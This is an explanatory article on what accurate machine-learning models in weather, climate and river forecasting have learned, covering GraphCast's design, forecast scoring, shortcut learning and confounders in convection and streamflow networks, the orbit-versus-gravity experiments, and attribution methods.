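# What accurate machine learning models in earth and climate science have learned

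## What these models are and how their accuracy is measured

Machine learning models in earth and climate science are programs, mostly neural networks, that use patterns in past data to predict the weather, the flow of a river or some part of the climate system. A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training gradually changes these parameters until the outputs come close to recorded values. Several such networks now forecast the weather about as well as the best physics-based models, and better on many measures, though nobody wrote down the rules they use. Researchers have therefore begun to examine networks that already predict well, to find out which relations the networks have learned from the data and whether those relations govern the real atmosphere or river.

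### Physics-based models and reanalysis

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses equations for the laws of motion and the conservation of mass and energy to compute how the wind, temperature, pressure and moisture in each box will change over the next few minutes. It then repeats the calculation from the new values. Weather services have forecast this way since the 1950s. The usual benchmark is the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Its boxes are about 9 km wide and lie on 137 levels, and it moves forward 450 seconds at a time, according to the inventory of forecast models in *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026). Some processes, especially clouds, are too small for the grid to resolve, so the model uses a parameterisation, which estimates their combined effect from the conditions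 that the grid does resolve.

Such a model needs to start from a complete picture of the atmosphere, but observations from stations, balloons and satellites leave gaps. Forecasters fill the gaps by correcting a recent forecast towards the observations. A reanalysis applies that procedure to past decades with one fixed version of the model, producing a complete gridded record of past weather. Most AI weather models train on ECMWF's reanalysis, ERA5, which has hourly data on a grid of 0.25 degrees, or about 28 km at the equator.

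ERA5 was produced with a version of the IFS that ECMWF ran in 2016 (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, *GraphCast*, 2022). A network trained on ERA5 therefore learns from a blend of measurements and physics-based model output, with the model supplying a large share where measurements are sparse. Parts of ERA5 also have known errors, and Lam and colleagues left rainfall out of their scoring because ERA5's rainfall data are biased. ERA5 is still the common starting point for training. For example, ECMWF pre-trains the second version of its AI ensemble on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2022, then adjusts it on operational data from 2018 to 2024.

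### Networks for weather, clouds and rivers

A learned global weather model takes the current state of the whole atmosphere and predicts a later one. Two examples are Google DeepMind's GraphCast and Huawei's slightly earlier Pangu-Weather, which have the same resolution. Lam and colleagues compared them on 252 measures, and GraphCast did better on 99.2% of them. Microsoft's Aurora is much larger, with 1.3 billion parameters to GraphCast's 36.7 million, and uses a transformer, the type of network behind large language models (Beylich, Tempest and colleagues, *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, 2026).

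A learned parameterisation is only one part of a physics-based climate model. Convective clouds range in size from centimetres to hundreds of kilometres, so no global grid resolves them all, and modellers have traditionally represented them with empirical or idealised formulas. Bracco, Brajart and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning for the Physics of Climate*, describe two ways data can help. If the formula has the right form but its constants are uncertain, modellers can use data to estimate them. If the form is uncertain, a neural network can learn the whole relation from observations or from simulations on a much finer grid. For example, the network might take the temperature and humidity of one column of air and predict the heating and drying that clouds would cause there. The climate model runs the network at every time step, so the network's errors affect its later inputs.

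A river-flow network predicts the flow at a river gauge for one catchment at a time, where a catchment is the land that drains past the gauge. Its inputs are a long run of daily rainfall, temperature and sunshine, plus fixed facts such as the catchment's area, slope and soil. The usual design, the long short-term memory network, carries a set of numbers forward from day to day and updates them with each day's weather. If such a network predicts a spring flood from winter snowfall, those numbers must contain some information about the snow.

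### One step of GraphCast

GraphCast takes the current state of the atmosphere and the state six hours earlier, and predicts the state six hours ahead. Each state has 227 numbers at each of 1,038,240 grid points. Most of these are temperature, humidity, three components of wind and geopotential (in effect the height of a pressure surface) on 37 levels. The other five are surface quantities such as sea-level pressure. The model also takes as input incoming sunlight, the time of day and year, position, the height of the ground and a land–sea mask.

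An encoder moves all this onto a mesh. The mesh starts as an icosahedron, a solid with 12 corners and 20 triangular faces, around the globe. Splitting every triangle into four, six times over, gives 40,962 nearly evenly spaced nodes. For each node, the encoder condenses the input from nearby grid points into 512 numbers. Together, these about 21 million numbers are GraphCast's first hidden state. A hidden state is the set of numbers a network holds at a stage between its input and its output. Training alone determines what the 512 numbers represent, and none of them has a label such as "temperature" or "wind".

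Sixteen processing steps follow. In each of them every node receives messages from its neighbours along the edges of the mesh, and a small network turns the sum of those messages and the node's own 512 numbers into an update. GraphCast adds the update to what the node already held:

$$h_k = h_{k-1} + F_k(h_{k-1}), \qquad k = 1, \dots, 16$$

Here $h_k$ is the hidden state after step $k$ and $F_k$ is the function the network has learned for that step. Each edge also has numbers, which change in the same way. The mesh includes the long edges of its coarser versions as well as the short ones, so information can cross an ocean in very few steps.

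The decoder then returns to the original grid. Each grid point draws on the three mesh nodes around it and produces 227 numbers, which GraphCast adds to the latest input state. The network thus predicts a change:

$$\hat{X}^{t+1} = X^t + \hat{Y}^t$$

GraphCast takes each six-hour forecast as input to predict the next six hours. Forty of these steps make a ten-day forecast, which takes under a minute on a single chip. The IFS takes 450-second steps, so it needs 48 of them to cover six hours. No law of physics is built into GraphCast's steps. It was trained only to reduce the squared difference between its forecasts and ERA5, first over a single step and eventually over three days.

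### Scoring a forecast

The commonest score is the root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. Its companion R² compares the squared errors with the variation in the observations themselves:

$$\text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat{x}_i-x_i)^2}, \qquad R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i(\hat{x}_i-x_i)^2}{\sum_i(x_i-\bar{x})^2}$$

The forecast value is $\hat{x}_i$, the observed value is $x_i$, and $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the observations. If the temperatures on four days were 10, 12, 15 and 19 °C and the forecasts were 11, 12, 13 and 20 °C, the errors would be 1, 0, −2 and 1. Their squares add up to 6 and average 1.5, so the RMSE is about 1.2 °C. The observations have a mean of 14, and their squared distances from it add up to 46, so R² is 1 − 6/46, or 0.87. A perfect forecast would have an R² of 1, and forecasting the mean every day would give 0. If the temperatures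 had varied less, at 13, 14, 14 and 15 °C, the same errors would still give an RMSE of 1.2 °C, but R² would drop to 1 − 6/2 = −2, far worse than forecasting the mean. Hydrologists often use R², which they call Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, because it lets them compare a large river with a small one.

Real forecasts show a milder form of the same effect. Haiden (2026), in *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS*, reports an RMSE of 2.74 K for five-day temperature forecasts in the US Midwest and 4.74 K in Siberia. Temperatures also vary more in Siberia. Dividing each error by the typical size of the local variations gives 0.47 for the Midwest and 0.67 for Siberia, which narrows the gap.

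Developers usually measure accuracy with a held-out test, which scores the model on data kept out of training, usually the later years of the same record, because a score on the training data is a poor measure of accuracy on new data. Lam and colleagues trained GraphCast on data from 1979 to 2015 and used 2016 and 2017 to choose between designs. They froze every choice before looking at data from 2018 onward, then retrained the model on all the years before the test. For 2018, GraphCast had a lower RMSE than the high-resolution version of the IFS on 90.3% of 1,380 combinations of variable, level and lead time. Most of the combinations where it did worse were in the stratosphere, to which the training objective gave very little weight.

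This design guards well against memorised answers. But a model can still score well by relying on relations that hold throughout the record and might fail outside it, because the test years come from the same reanalysis system and nearly the same climate.

### AI and physics-based models in 2026

Which kind of model is more accurate now depends on the variable and on how accuracy is measured. ECMWF runs its own AI model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), alongside the IFS. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, AIFS has errors 5 to 15% lower than the IFS for most variables up to 15 days ahead. It also predicts the positions of tropical cyclones more accurately, but it tends to underestimate their strength, and its 31 km grid is much coarser than that of the IFS. Haiden finds AIFS less accurate than the IFS for temperature in mountainous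 areas. The second version of AIFS also forecasts ocean waves, and AlphaGalileo's *Significant update to ECMWF's key forecasting systems IFS and AIFS* reports that these forecasts are substantially better than those of the newest IFS.

For near-surface wind, however, *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, 2026) found that the raw IFS forecasts were substantially better than those of AIFS at every lead time. The study compared the two systems' ensembles, sets of 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states, with measurements from 9,246 stations between July and November 2025. Statistically correcting each system's systematic errors removed much of the difference, which suggests that AIFS's coarse grid and local biases account for a good part of it.

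RMSE can make a learned model look better than it is. A storm forecast 200 km from its true position is penalised twice, once where the storm was missed and once where it was wrongly predicted, so a network can reduce its squared error by blurring features it cannot place. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues found this blurring in a comparison supported by the World Meteorological Organization, which used 122 start dates in 2024 and forecasts from eleven institutions. The AI models based on GraphCast's design matched ECMWF's physics-based model in RMSE for temperature at 500 hPa, roughly 5.5 km up. Yet by day 10 every AI model had too little energy in its winds at scales below about 2,000 km, and the one with the lowest error after day 7 was also the smoothest. But blurring doesn't explain all of GraphCast's lead. When Lam and colleagues blurred GraphCast and the IFS by the best amount for each,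 GraphCast still did better on 88% of the measures.

### Two balances that a forecast should respect

A forecast can be close to the truth on average and still contain physically impossible states, such as the negative rainfall that McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues cite in AI forecasts. Subtler checks of physical consistency use known relations between variables, and two of these relations come up often.

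Hydrostatic balance is the balance between gravity, which pulls air down, and the fall of pressure with height, which pushes it up:

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial z} = -\rho g$$

Here $p$ is pressure, $z$ height, $\rho$ the density of the air and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. Near the ground, pressure falls by about 12 hPa for every 100 metres of height. Warm air is less dense, so pressure falls more slowly in it and the pressure surfaces lie further apart. Temperature and geopotential are therefore related, but GraphCast outputs them separately, and nothing in its design forces them to satisfy this relation.

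Geostrophic balance concerns horizontal wind. Air starts to move from high pressure to low, the Earth's rotation deflects it, and on large scales the two effects nearly cancel, so that the wind blows along the lines of equal pressure with a speed of

$$V_g = \frac{1}{\rho\,|f|}\,\lvert\nabla_h p\rvert, \qquad f = 2\Omega\sin\varphi$$

where $\nabla_h p$ is the horizontal pressure gradient, $\Omega$ the Earth's rotation rate and $\varphi$ the latitude. At 45 degrees, a pressure difference of 1 hPa over 100 km gives a wind of about 8 metres per second. The relation breaks down near the equator, where $f$ goes to zero, and it weakens at small scales. Beylich and colleagues accordingly compare actual with geostrophic wind only beyond 20 degrees of latitude, and expect a close match only for large weather systems.

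### Why inspect a model that already predicts well

Trust is the reason researchers give most readily for wanting to understand how these models work. Lives depend on the warnings that weather services issue, and McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues add that rules are starting to require explainable models for operational use. They also point out that developers of physics-based models have always studied what their models are sensitive to, so this interest is not unique to AI.

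A more everyday reason to study what a model has learned is to fix its faults. In the same comparison, most AI models drifted colder as the forecast went on, and the scores showed the drift but not its cause. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues suspect a mismatch between ERA5 and the newer data later used to adjust the models, partly because a German model with different training data stayed stable. Beylich and colleagues complain more generally that developers often cannot tell where a network's faults arise or how to correct them.

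Another reason to study what these models have learned is that they may be used in new settings. Nobody can test a model on data from a climate that has not happened yet, and AI models have already done poorly on record-breaking weather. Bracco and colleagues count generalisation and interpretability among the critical requirements for machine learning in climate physics. The last reason is scientific curiosity, since a network that forecasts well may have learned regularities that meteorologists have missed.

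Beylich and colleagues, who decode a provisional forecast from the hidden state after each processing step, describe three possibilities for what an AI weather model has learned. The pessimistic view is that it merely interpolates among situations in its training data. It may instead solve the known physical equations implicitly. Or it may encode the physics in a new way, which they find the most intriguing possibility because scientists who could read the encoding could learn something about the atmosphere.

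These possibilities imply different behavior outside the training data. An interpolator should go wrong in conditions unlike any in the past. A network that solves the equations should maintain the physical balances and react to a disturbance as the atmosphere would. One with its own encoding might behave just as well, even if a search of its hidden states failed to find the textbook quantities. Any of these networks could have a low RMSE on later years of ERA5, and a single network could well interpolate in the tropics and do something closer to physics in the mid-latitudes.

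## How accurate predictions come to rest on the wrong features

Very different networks can have the same low error on later years of ERA5. A model that predicts held-out data well may not have learned the relation that produces the outcome, and it may not work in other places and climates. The claim that it predicts held-out data well is also less certain than it looks.

### From a good score to trust elsewhere

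A held-out test is easier the more the test data resemble the training data. If the two come from neighbouring places or days, a model can score well by more or less copying the nearest training example. Some maps of forest biomass got their good scores this way.

A high test score is weak evidence that a model has learned the relation that holds in nature, because training rewards any function of the inputs that gives the right outputs, whether or not nature works that way. In *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence*, O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues (2025) distinguish three kinds of knowledge about a model: that it performs well, which inputs its outputs go with, and which of its parts are responsible. A test score gives only the first. They note that physics-based climate models can also get the right answer for the wrong reasons. But when such a model goes wrong, its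 developers can often trace the fault to one component, such as the cloud parameterisation.

The final step, applying the relation to other conditions, can fail even if the network has learned the right relation over the range of its training data. Brenowitz, Beucler and colleagues (2020) point out in *Interpreting and Stabilizing Machine-Learning Parametrizations of Convection* that nothing limits a neural network's output once its inputs leave that range. A random forest, by contrast, averages over training examples, so its predictions can never be more extreme than those examples. A model can also work in new settings without having learned the causal relation. Kepler, for example, used ellipses to predict the positions of planets without a law of gravity.

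### Shortcuts, confounders and reversed causes

A spurious feature is a property of the input that goes with the right answer in the training data but does not produce it, so the association may not hold in other data. The best-known example comes from image recognition. In 2019 Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a classifier that was good at recognising horses in a standard collection of photographs. They used attribution, which assigns each part of the input a share of the prediction, and found that the classifier relied on a source tag printed on about a fifth of the horse pictures. The classifier no longer recognised the horse when they removed the tag, and it labelled a car a horse when they pasted the tag onto the picture. The held-out test pictures came from the same collection and had the same tags, so relying on the tag raised the test score. Lapuschkin and colleagues named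 such models after Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s but was reacting to its questioner's posture.

Robert Geirhos and colleagues described the general pattern in 2020 and called it shortcut learning. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions. For example, a classifier may fail to recognize a cow on a beach because the cows in its training pictures stood on grass.

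In earth science, a spurious feature usually has a physical origin. It may share a cause, called a confounder, with the outcome. The summer sun both warms the air and dries the soil, so air temperature predicts drying better than it would through its own effect on the soil alone. The feature may also be a result of the outcome. A wet street is an excellent predictor of rain, but wetting a street doesn't cause rain.

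Underspecification is a different problem, which comes from the training procedure rather than any single input. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues used the term from 2020 for procedures that can return many models with equally good held-out scores but different behaviour in use. They trained the same network repeatedly, changing only the random numbers that set its starting point. The copies scored almost the same on the ordinary test but differed much more on harder tests, such as eye scans from a type of camera missing from the training data. So one training run may produce a network that relies on a shortcut and the next run one that does not, and people could not tell them apart by their test scores. The image models in these studies are now old, but the argument applies to any model that people choose by its test score.

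### A worked example

Suppose the quantity to predict is $y = 2a$, where $a$ varies from case to case with variance 1. A second input, $b$, equals $a$ plus independent noise with variance 0.01. The input $b$ has no influence on $y$, but it is strongly correlated with $a$.

A model that predicts $2b$ is wrong by twice the noise, so its mean squared error is $4 \times 0.01 = 0.04$. The variance of $y$ is 4, which gives

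$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{0.04}{4} = 0.99$$

Any held-out test from the same conditions will confirm this. Now let the climate change so that $b$ goes up by 1 everywhere while $a$ stays as it was. The model's error is now 2 plus twice the noise, its mean squared error is 4.04, and

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{4.04}{4} = -0.01$$

The model is now slightly worse than always predicting the mean. The correlation between $2b$ and $y$ is still 0.995, because a constant offset does not affect correlation, so a researcher who checked only the correlation would miss the drop in accuracy.

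A model can also mix the two inputs:

| Model | R² before the shift | R² after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| $2a$ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $a + b$ | 0.9975 | 0.75 |
| $2b$ | 0.99 | −0.01 |

The three models score within 0.01 of each other on the original test, which still ranks them correctly. The ranking can be wrong if $a$ is hard to measure. If the instrument for $a$ adds noise with a variance of 0.04, the model that uses the true cause has an R² of only 0.96, against 0.99 for the model that uses $b$, so anyone who chooses by score will pick the wrong model. A model trained on both inputs would give $b$ four times the weight of the measured $a$. This situation is common in the earth sciences, where a cause is often hard to observe and its by-products are easy to observe.

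### Storms and the moisture above them

Convection schemes are the clearest case of a network that mistook an effect for a cause. Brenowitz and Bretherton (2019), in *Spatially Extended Tests of a Neural Network Parametrization Trained by Coarse-graining*, wanted a network to stand in for storm clouds in a coarse model. Their training data came from 80 days of a simulated ocean planet on a 4 km grid, fine enough for storms to form without a parameterisation. They averaged this simulation over boxes 160 km wide and calculated which changes in each box a coarse model could not account for by itself:

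$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial t} = \left(\frac{\partial s}{\partial t}\right)_{\text{coarse}} + Q_1, \qquad \frac{\partial q}{\partial t} = \left(\frac{\partial q}{\partial t}\right)_{\text{coarse}} + Q_2$$

Here $s$ measures the heat in the air and $q$ the water. The network had to predict the leftover heating $Q_1$ and moistening $Q_2$ at every height from the values of $s$ and $q$ in the same column of air, plus the sea surface temperature and the incoming sunlight.

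Earlier networks of this kind had done well in a single column with the surrounding weather prescribed. In a full coarse model, the network's heating changes the winds, which change the network's next input. The coupled simulation crashed within days, and adding a penalty for instability to the training objective did not prevent the crash.

To find the fault, Brenowitz and Bretherton computed how each output changes when one input changes slightly. Experiments with storm-resolving models had already shown that heating at a given height depends mainly on the air below, because storms grow upwards. But the network responded most strongly to humidity near 200 hPa, about 12 km up. One extra gram of water per kilogram of air there made it predict more than 10 grams per kilogram per day of additional drying at all lower levels, which makes no physical sense.

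The correlation was real, since storms carry water to that height and make the upper air moist when it rains below. This moisture comes and goes within about three hours, which was also the interval between snapshots in the training data. Rain and upper-air moisture therefore appeared together, and the network could not learn which came first. Brenowitz and Bretherton think more frequent output from the fine simulation might have reduced the problem.

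Coupling turned the mistake into a feedback loop. A little extra moisture aloft made the network predict more rain and heating. The heating made the air rise faster, which carried more moisture aloft. Storms one grid box wide grew until the simulation broke down. No test on stored data could have revealed this, because the upper-air moisture in that data always comes from real storms, not the network's own errors.

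Brenowitz and Bretherton then trained a network without inputs of humidity from above about the 450 hPa level or temperature from above about the 225 hPa level. Its strongest responses were about a tenth as strong, and the coupled model ran for up to 100 days without crashing. Over ten-day forecasts, its temperature and humidity errors were about half those of the same coarse model with no scheme for unresolved storms. This is a weak comparison, because the simpler model broke down after nine or ten days. The repaired model also drifted. Tropical rain decreased, and the large tropical overturning circulation lost half its strength within ten days. *Coupled online learning as a way to tackle instabilities and biases* (2019) suggests that the drift may come from the averaging step, which assumes that the coarse model moves heat and water in the same way as the averaged fine simulation.

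In a follow-up, Brenowitz and colleagues tested whether humidity or temperature had caused the crash. They connected the network's responses to simplified equations for gravity waves, the waves that spread through layered air after a disturbance, and looked for waves that grow. With all inputs present, growing waves travelled at up to 50 metres per second. Removing upper-air temperature left the maximum speed at 50, and removing upper-air humidity instead raised it to 100. Removing both lowered it to 1 metre per second, and growing waves that slow do not crash the coupled model. Both inputs had to be removed, although anyone looking at the network's responses would have suspected humidity first.

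Removing the upper-air inputs did not help a network trained on simulations from another climate model, which runs a small storm-resolving model inside each of its grid columns. This network had nine layers, compared with three in the earlier one, and it crashed every simulation within 2 to 15 days. Brenowitz and colleagues suspect an imperfect fit and too little tuning. Another network with the same architecture ran stably for years, in a simulation first described in *Deep learning to represent sub-grid processes in climate models* (2018). The difference looks like a case of underspecification, but the two networks also had different training simulations, which could explain it. The pair does show that a crash doesn't prove a network has reversed cause and effect.

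### Choosing inputs by cause

Brenowitz and Bretherton could remove the right inputs by hand because meteorologists know that storms moisten the upper air. In *Causally-Informed Deep Learning to Improve Climate Models and Projections* (2024), Fernando Iglesias-Suarez and colleagues used an algorithm to choose which inputs to remove. Causal discovery algorithms like theirs start with all the inputs that correlate with an output, then drop any that add no information about it once the others are known. In the worked example, $b$ adds no information about $y$ once $a$ is known, so the algorithm would drop $b$ and keep $a$.

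Iglesias-Suarez and colleagues trained networks on the inputs kept by this selection and put them into the type of climate model in which removing the upper-air inputs had not helped. The simulations were stable and came close to the climate of the original model. Removing spurious inputs made the scheme easier to justify, but in climates outside the training data the networks did only about as well as networks trained without causal selection.

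Causal selection also relies on assumptions. If $a$ is measured with noise, as in the worked example, $b$ still carries information about $y$ after the algorithm accounts for the measured $a$, so the algorithm would keep $b$. An unrecorded common cause has the same effect. A causal algorithm also may not be able to determine the order of events from snapshots three hours apart, just as Brenowitz and Bretherton's network could not. *Towards Physically Consistent Deep Learning For Climate Model Parameterizations* (2024) selects inputs differently. A network first learns which few inputs it needs, then trains further on those alone, with little loss of accuracy. If a small subset of the inputs predicts about as well as the whole set, the accuracy score cannot show which inputs matter.

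Later networks also reversed cause and effect. *Interpretable multiscale Machine Learning-Based Parameterizations of Convection for ICON* (2023) describes learned schemes for a German climate model in a realistic setting. The network that scored best on held-out data had learned a reversed relation involving falling rain and snow. A version without those inputs did best in the coupled model. Choosing by held-out score would therefore have selected the wrong model, as in the example with the noisy instrument.

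Stability has nevertheless improved considerably. *Stable Machine-Learning Parameterization of Subgrid Processes in a Comprehensive Atmospheric Model* (2024) reports stable runs in a model far more like the ones climate centres use than the 2019 ocean-planet model was. In 2025 Helge Heuer and colleagues moved a learned convection scheme from one climate model into another and kept it stable for at least 20 simulated years. They added noise to the inputs during training, and some versions switched to a conventional scheme when the network's confidence was low. Neither measure requires the network to have learned the right causes. Coupled results also vary so much between networks that *Navigating the Noise* (2023) compares designs using ensembles of about a hundred networks. So although a stable run is better evidence than a good score on stored data, a single one does not show which relations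 a scheme has learned.

### Rivers in a warmer climate

Neural networks that predict river flow usually fit past flows better than process-based models, which calculate snow, soil moisture and evaporation explicitly. In 2022, Sungwook Wi and Scott Steinschneider asked whether the networks would also respond sensibly to warming. They trained a long short-term memory network on 15 catchments in California and compared it with three process-based models. Then they raised the temperatures in the input and kept the rainfall the same.

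Warmer air should evaporate more water, so a smaller share of the rain should reach the river, and all three process-based models predicted this. The network correctly predicted the seasonal shift in flow, with more in winter and less in summer. But in some catchments it predicted that a larger share of the rain would reach the river, even though the same rain and more evaporation leave no source for the extra water.

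A network trained on more than 500 catchments across the United States gave more realistic results, plausibly because the warm catchments in its training data roughly resemble what cold ones might become. Training on more varied catchments did not solve the problem, though. In a 2024 study of 212 catchments around the Great Lakes, Wi and Steinschneider found the opposite error. When they estimated the air's demand for water from the energy available, the process-based models typically predicted that warming would reduce average flow by 6 to 9%. The network predicted a reduction of about 20%, and a national network trained on 531 catchments predicted about 25%.

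A confounder probably explains the excessive losses. In the historical record, hot days tend to be sunny, and sunshine supplies most of the energy for evaporation. Temperature therefore works well as a stand-in for that energy. Greenhouse warming raises the temperature without a matching increase in sunshine, so a network that relies on temperature will predict too much evaporation. Wi and Steinschneider also tried networks that cannot create or destroy water, but that constraint was not enough by itself. The network that responded most like the process-based models also had a built-in link between the air's demand for water and the amount that evaporates.

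Peter Reichert and colleagues reached a similar result in 2024 with other American catchments. Their machine learning models fitted the records better than conventional ones, including in the years kept for validation. But when the researchers changed the inputs, the size and sometimes even the sign of the models' response depended on the training data. This is very close to what D'Amour and colleagues meant by underspecification.

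No one has observed these catchments under several degrees of warming with unchanged rain, so the comparison relies on physical reasoning and on other models that may themselves be wrong. A 20% loss of flow is suspicious but possible, while extra flow from the same rain is much harder to defend.

### Orbits without gravity

Nobody has an exact law for rivers or storms to compare a network with, but planets are simpler, and Newton's laws describe their motion. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, used these laws to simulate ten million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. Its R² was above 0.9999 on solar systems that were not in its training data.

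They then tested whether the network had arrived at Newton's law of gravity, in which the force between two bodies depends on their masses and distance:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network, which means they trained it further on a small new task, here predicting the force on a planet. A network that already works with forces should learn this quickly and extend it correctly to new orbits. The predicted forces were poor. To find the law they implied, Vafa and colleagues used symbolic regression, a search for a simple formula that reproduces a set of numbers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not contain the distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities gave Newton's law every time.

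Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network relies on a patchwork of task-specific rules. Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest how this can happen. Networks trained to predict legal moves retained little information about the board beyond what that task required. They often reconstructed the board incorrectly, but the incorrect board allowed the same legal moves as the real one.

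Two replies from February 2026 dispute how much the orbit result proves. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the design of the network. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol, so at the start of training the network represented neighbouring positions as no more alike than distant ones. Even after training, the best straight-line fit between the network's representation of the symbols and the true coordinates had an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. Force depends on distance, so it is hard to calculate without an accurate representation of position.

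Liu and colleagues trained their own networks on continuous coordinates and varied how many past positions each could use. For short time steps, Newton's laws need only two:

$$\vec r(t+\Delta t) \approx 2\,\vec r(t) - \vec r(t-\Delta t) - \Delta t^2\,\frac{GM}{|\vec r(t)|^3}\,\vec r(t)$$

The last term is the acceleration due to gravity. When the network was given two past positions, its hidden state contained the force almost exactly, with an R² of 0.999. With a hundred positions, the R² for the force dropped to about 0.9, and the hidden state instead contained the dimensions of the ellipse, with an R² of 0.998. Given a long history, the network fitted a curve and continued it, as Kepler would have done. Its predictions were also more accurate, because a curve through a hundred points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two.

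Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object instead to the test, because fine-tuning changes the network and so may destroy what it is supposed to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment without changing the trained network, using a probe, a small model that estimates a known quantity from a hidden state. On new kinds of orbit, the probe's estimate of the force had a correlation of 0.91 with the truth, compared with 0.45 for the same probe on the raw positions and 0.05 for the fine-tuned network. The fine-tuned network probably did badly because every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass, and training on such a narrow set weakened the network's record of speed and distance. Fine-tuning can also make a network seem to have learned something it hadn't. On simulated supernovas, which their networks predicted badly, the untouched network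 held almost no usable information about internal energy, but fine-tuning cut the error in estimates of it from 140% to 18%.

The replies weaken the claim that the network had learned nothing about gravity, but they do not show that it used gravity to predict orbits. Vafa and colleagues had already pointed out that many quantities may be readable from a hidden state and that a probe cannot show which of them the network uses. The 0.91 also comes with an average error of about 25%, which is far from an exact law. And according to Liu and colleagues, a network given a long history does better by fitting ellipses than by computing forces. An R² of 0.9999 is consistent with all of these interpretations.

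### Does a non-causal correlate do any harm?

A forecaster might reply that none of this matters as long as the correlation holds. People predicted storms from a falling barometer long before they understood why it worked. The orbit experiments support this view, since the curve-fitting network made better predictions than the one that worked with forces. Removing correlates can also make predictions worse. In the worked example with the noisy instrument, a model scores at most 0.96 without $b$ but can exceed 0.99 with it. The networks of Iglesias-Suarez and colleagues, which used carefully chosen inputs, did not do clearly better in new climates.

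The objection seems right for a single forecast under familiar conditions. But it assumes that the correlation will hold however people use the model, which was false in the convection case. The link between upper-air moisture and rain held in the data but broke because the network itself began to produce the moisture. Any model that takes its own output as input, including GraphCast, runs some risk of this, which is one reason to train such a model over several steps in a row, as Lam and colleagues did. *Causal Climate Emulation with Bayesian Filtering* (2025) notes that many learned weather models become unstable or physically unrealistic in the much longer runs that climate projections need, and that it is unclear whether they learn the physical processes.

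The objection also doesn't apply to questions about change. A water manager who asks what four degrees of warming would do to a river wants to know the effect of higher temperatures with sunshine unchanged. A network trained only on data in which the two rise and fall together has little basis for predicting that effect, however well it fits the past.

Even for ordinary forecasts, someone has to notice when a correlation stops holding. This is easy with a barometer, because the forecaster knows what the forecast depends on. GraphCast draws on the state of the whole atmosphere, and its accuracy score does not show which parts a given forecast depended on.

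## Which inputs a prediction depends on

Attribution, which assigns each input a share of one prediction, is the most common way to find out which inputs a forecast depended on. If the input is a map of sea surface temperatures, the result is a second map of the same shape, with the strongest colours where the temperature mattered most. Interest in such methods has grown in the earth sciences since 2018. In *Applications of Explainable artificial intelligence in Earth system science*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) counted 285 publications by the end of 2023 that used a method for explaining AI models.

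Most attribution methods explain one number at a time. GraphCast outputs about 236 million numbers at every step, so a researcher first has to pick one, such as the sea-level pressure over Paris, or combine many into one, such as the average wind over a region.

### Sensitivity and contribution

A prediction can depend on an input in two senses. Sensitivity is how much the prediction would change if the input changed slightly. Contribution is how much of the prediction is due to that input.

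Suppose a model has a single input, a temperature $T$, and predicts $F = 2T$. At $T = 15$ it predicts 30. One more degree would add 2 to the prediction, so the sensitivity is 2, as it is at every temperature. The temperature's contribution depends on the baseline, which is the state used for comparison. At $T = 15$, the temperature contributes 30 relative to a baseline of 0, where the model predicts 0, but only 2 relative to a baseline of 14, where it predicts 28. Sensitivity and contribution can have opposite signs. At $T = -5$, the sensitivity is still 2, but the contribution relative to 0 is −10.

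If a model adds up many inputs $x_i$ with weights $w_i$, each input contributes

$$A_i = w_i\,(x_i - \hat{x}_i)$$

where $\hat{x}_i$ is its baseline value. As Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, point out, most people would give the answer $w_i x_i$ without thinking, and that is correct only for a baseline of zero. So even a model this simple has no single correct attribution.

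### Five ways to calculate it

The simplest method is to compute the gradient, which measures how sensitive the chosen output is to each input. Its components are the derivatives $\partial F/\partial x_i$ of the output with respect to each input. Training software already computes derivatives, so one backward pass through the network gives the gradient for all inputs at once. This takes little computation, even for a global weather model.

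Input times gradient turns this into a contribution by multiplying each input by its own gradient:

$$A_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}$$

For $F = 2T$ at $T = 15$, input times gradient gives 30, which is correct for a baseline of zero. The method can fail when the relation is not a straight line. Evaporation, for example, rises with soil moisture until the soil is wet enough and then levels off. Suppose a network predicts 1 unit of evaporation for each unit of soil moisture up to 4, and stays at 4 beyond that. At 10 units of soil moisture the gradient is 0, so input times gradient is also 0, even though the network predicts 4 units more evaporation than it would for dry soil.

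Integrated gradients deals with this by looking at the whole way from the baseline to the actual input:

$$A_i = (x_i-\hat{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(\hat{x}+\alpha(x-\hat{x})\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The researcher chooses a baseline, moves from it to the actual input in small equal steps, computes the gradient at each step, and averages the results. An input's contribution is its average gradient multiplied by its total change. In the soil example, the gradient is 1 for the first 40% of the way and 0 for the rest, so the average is 0.4, and 0.4 × 10 gives the correct contribution of 4. The contributions of all inputs add up to the difference between the prediction and the model's output at the baseline.

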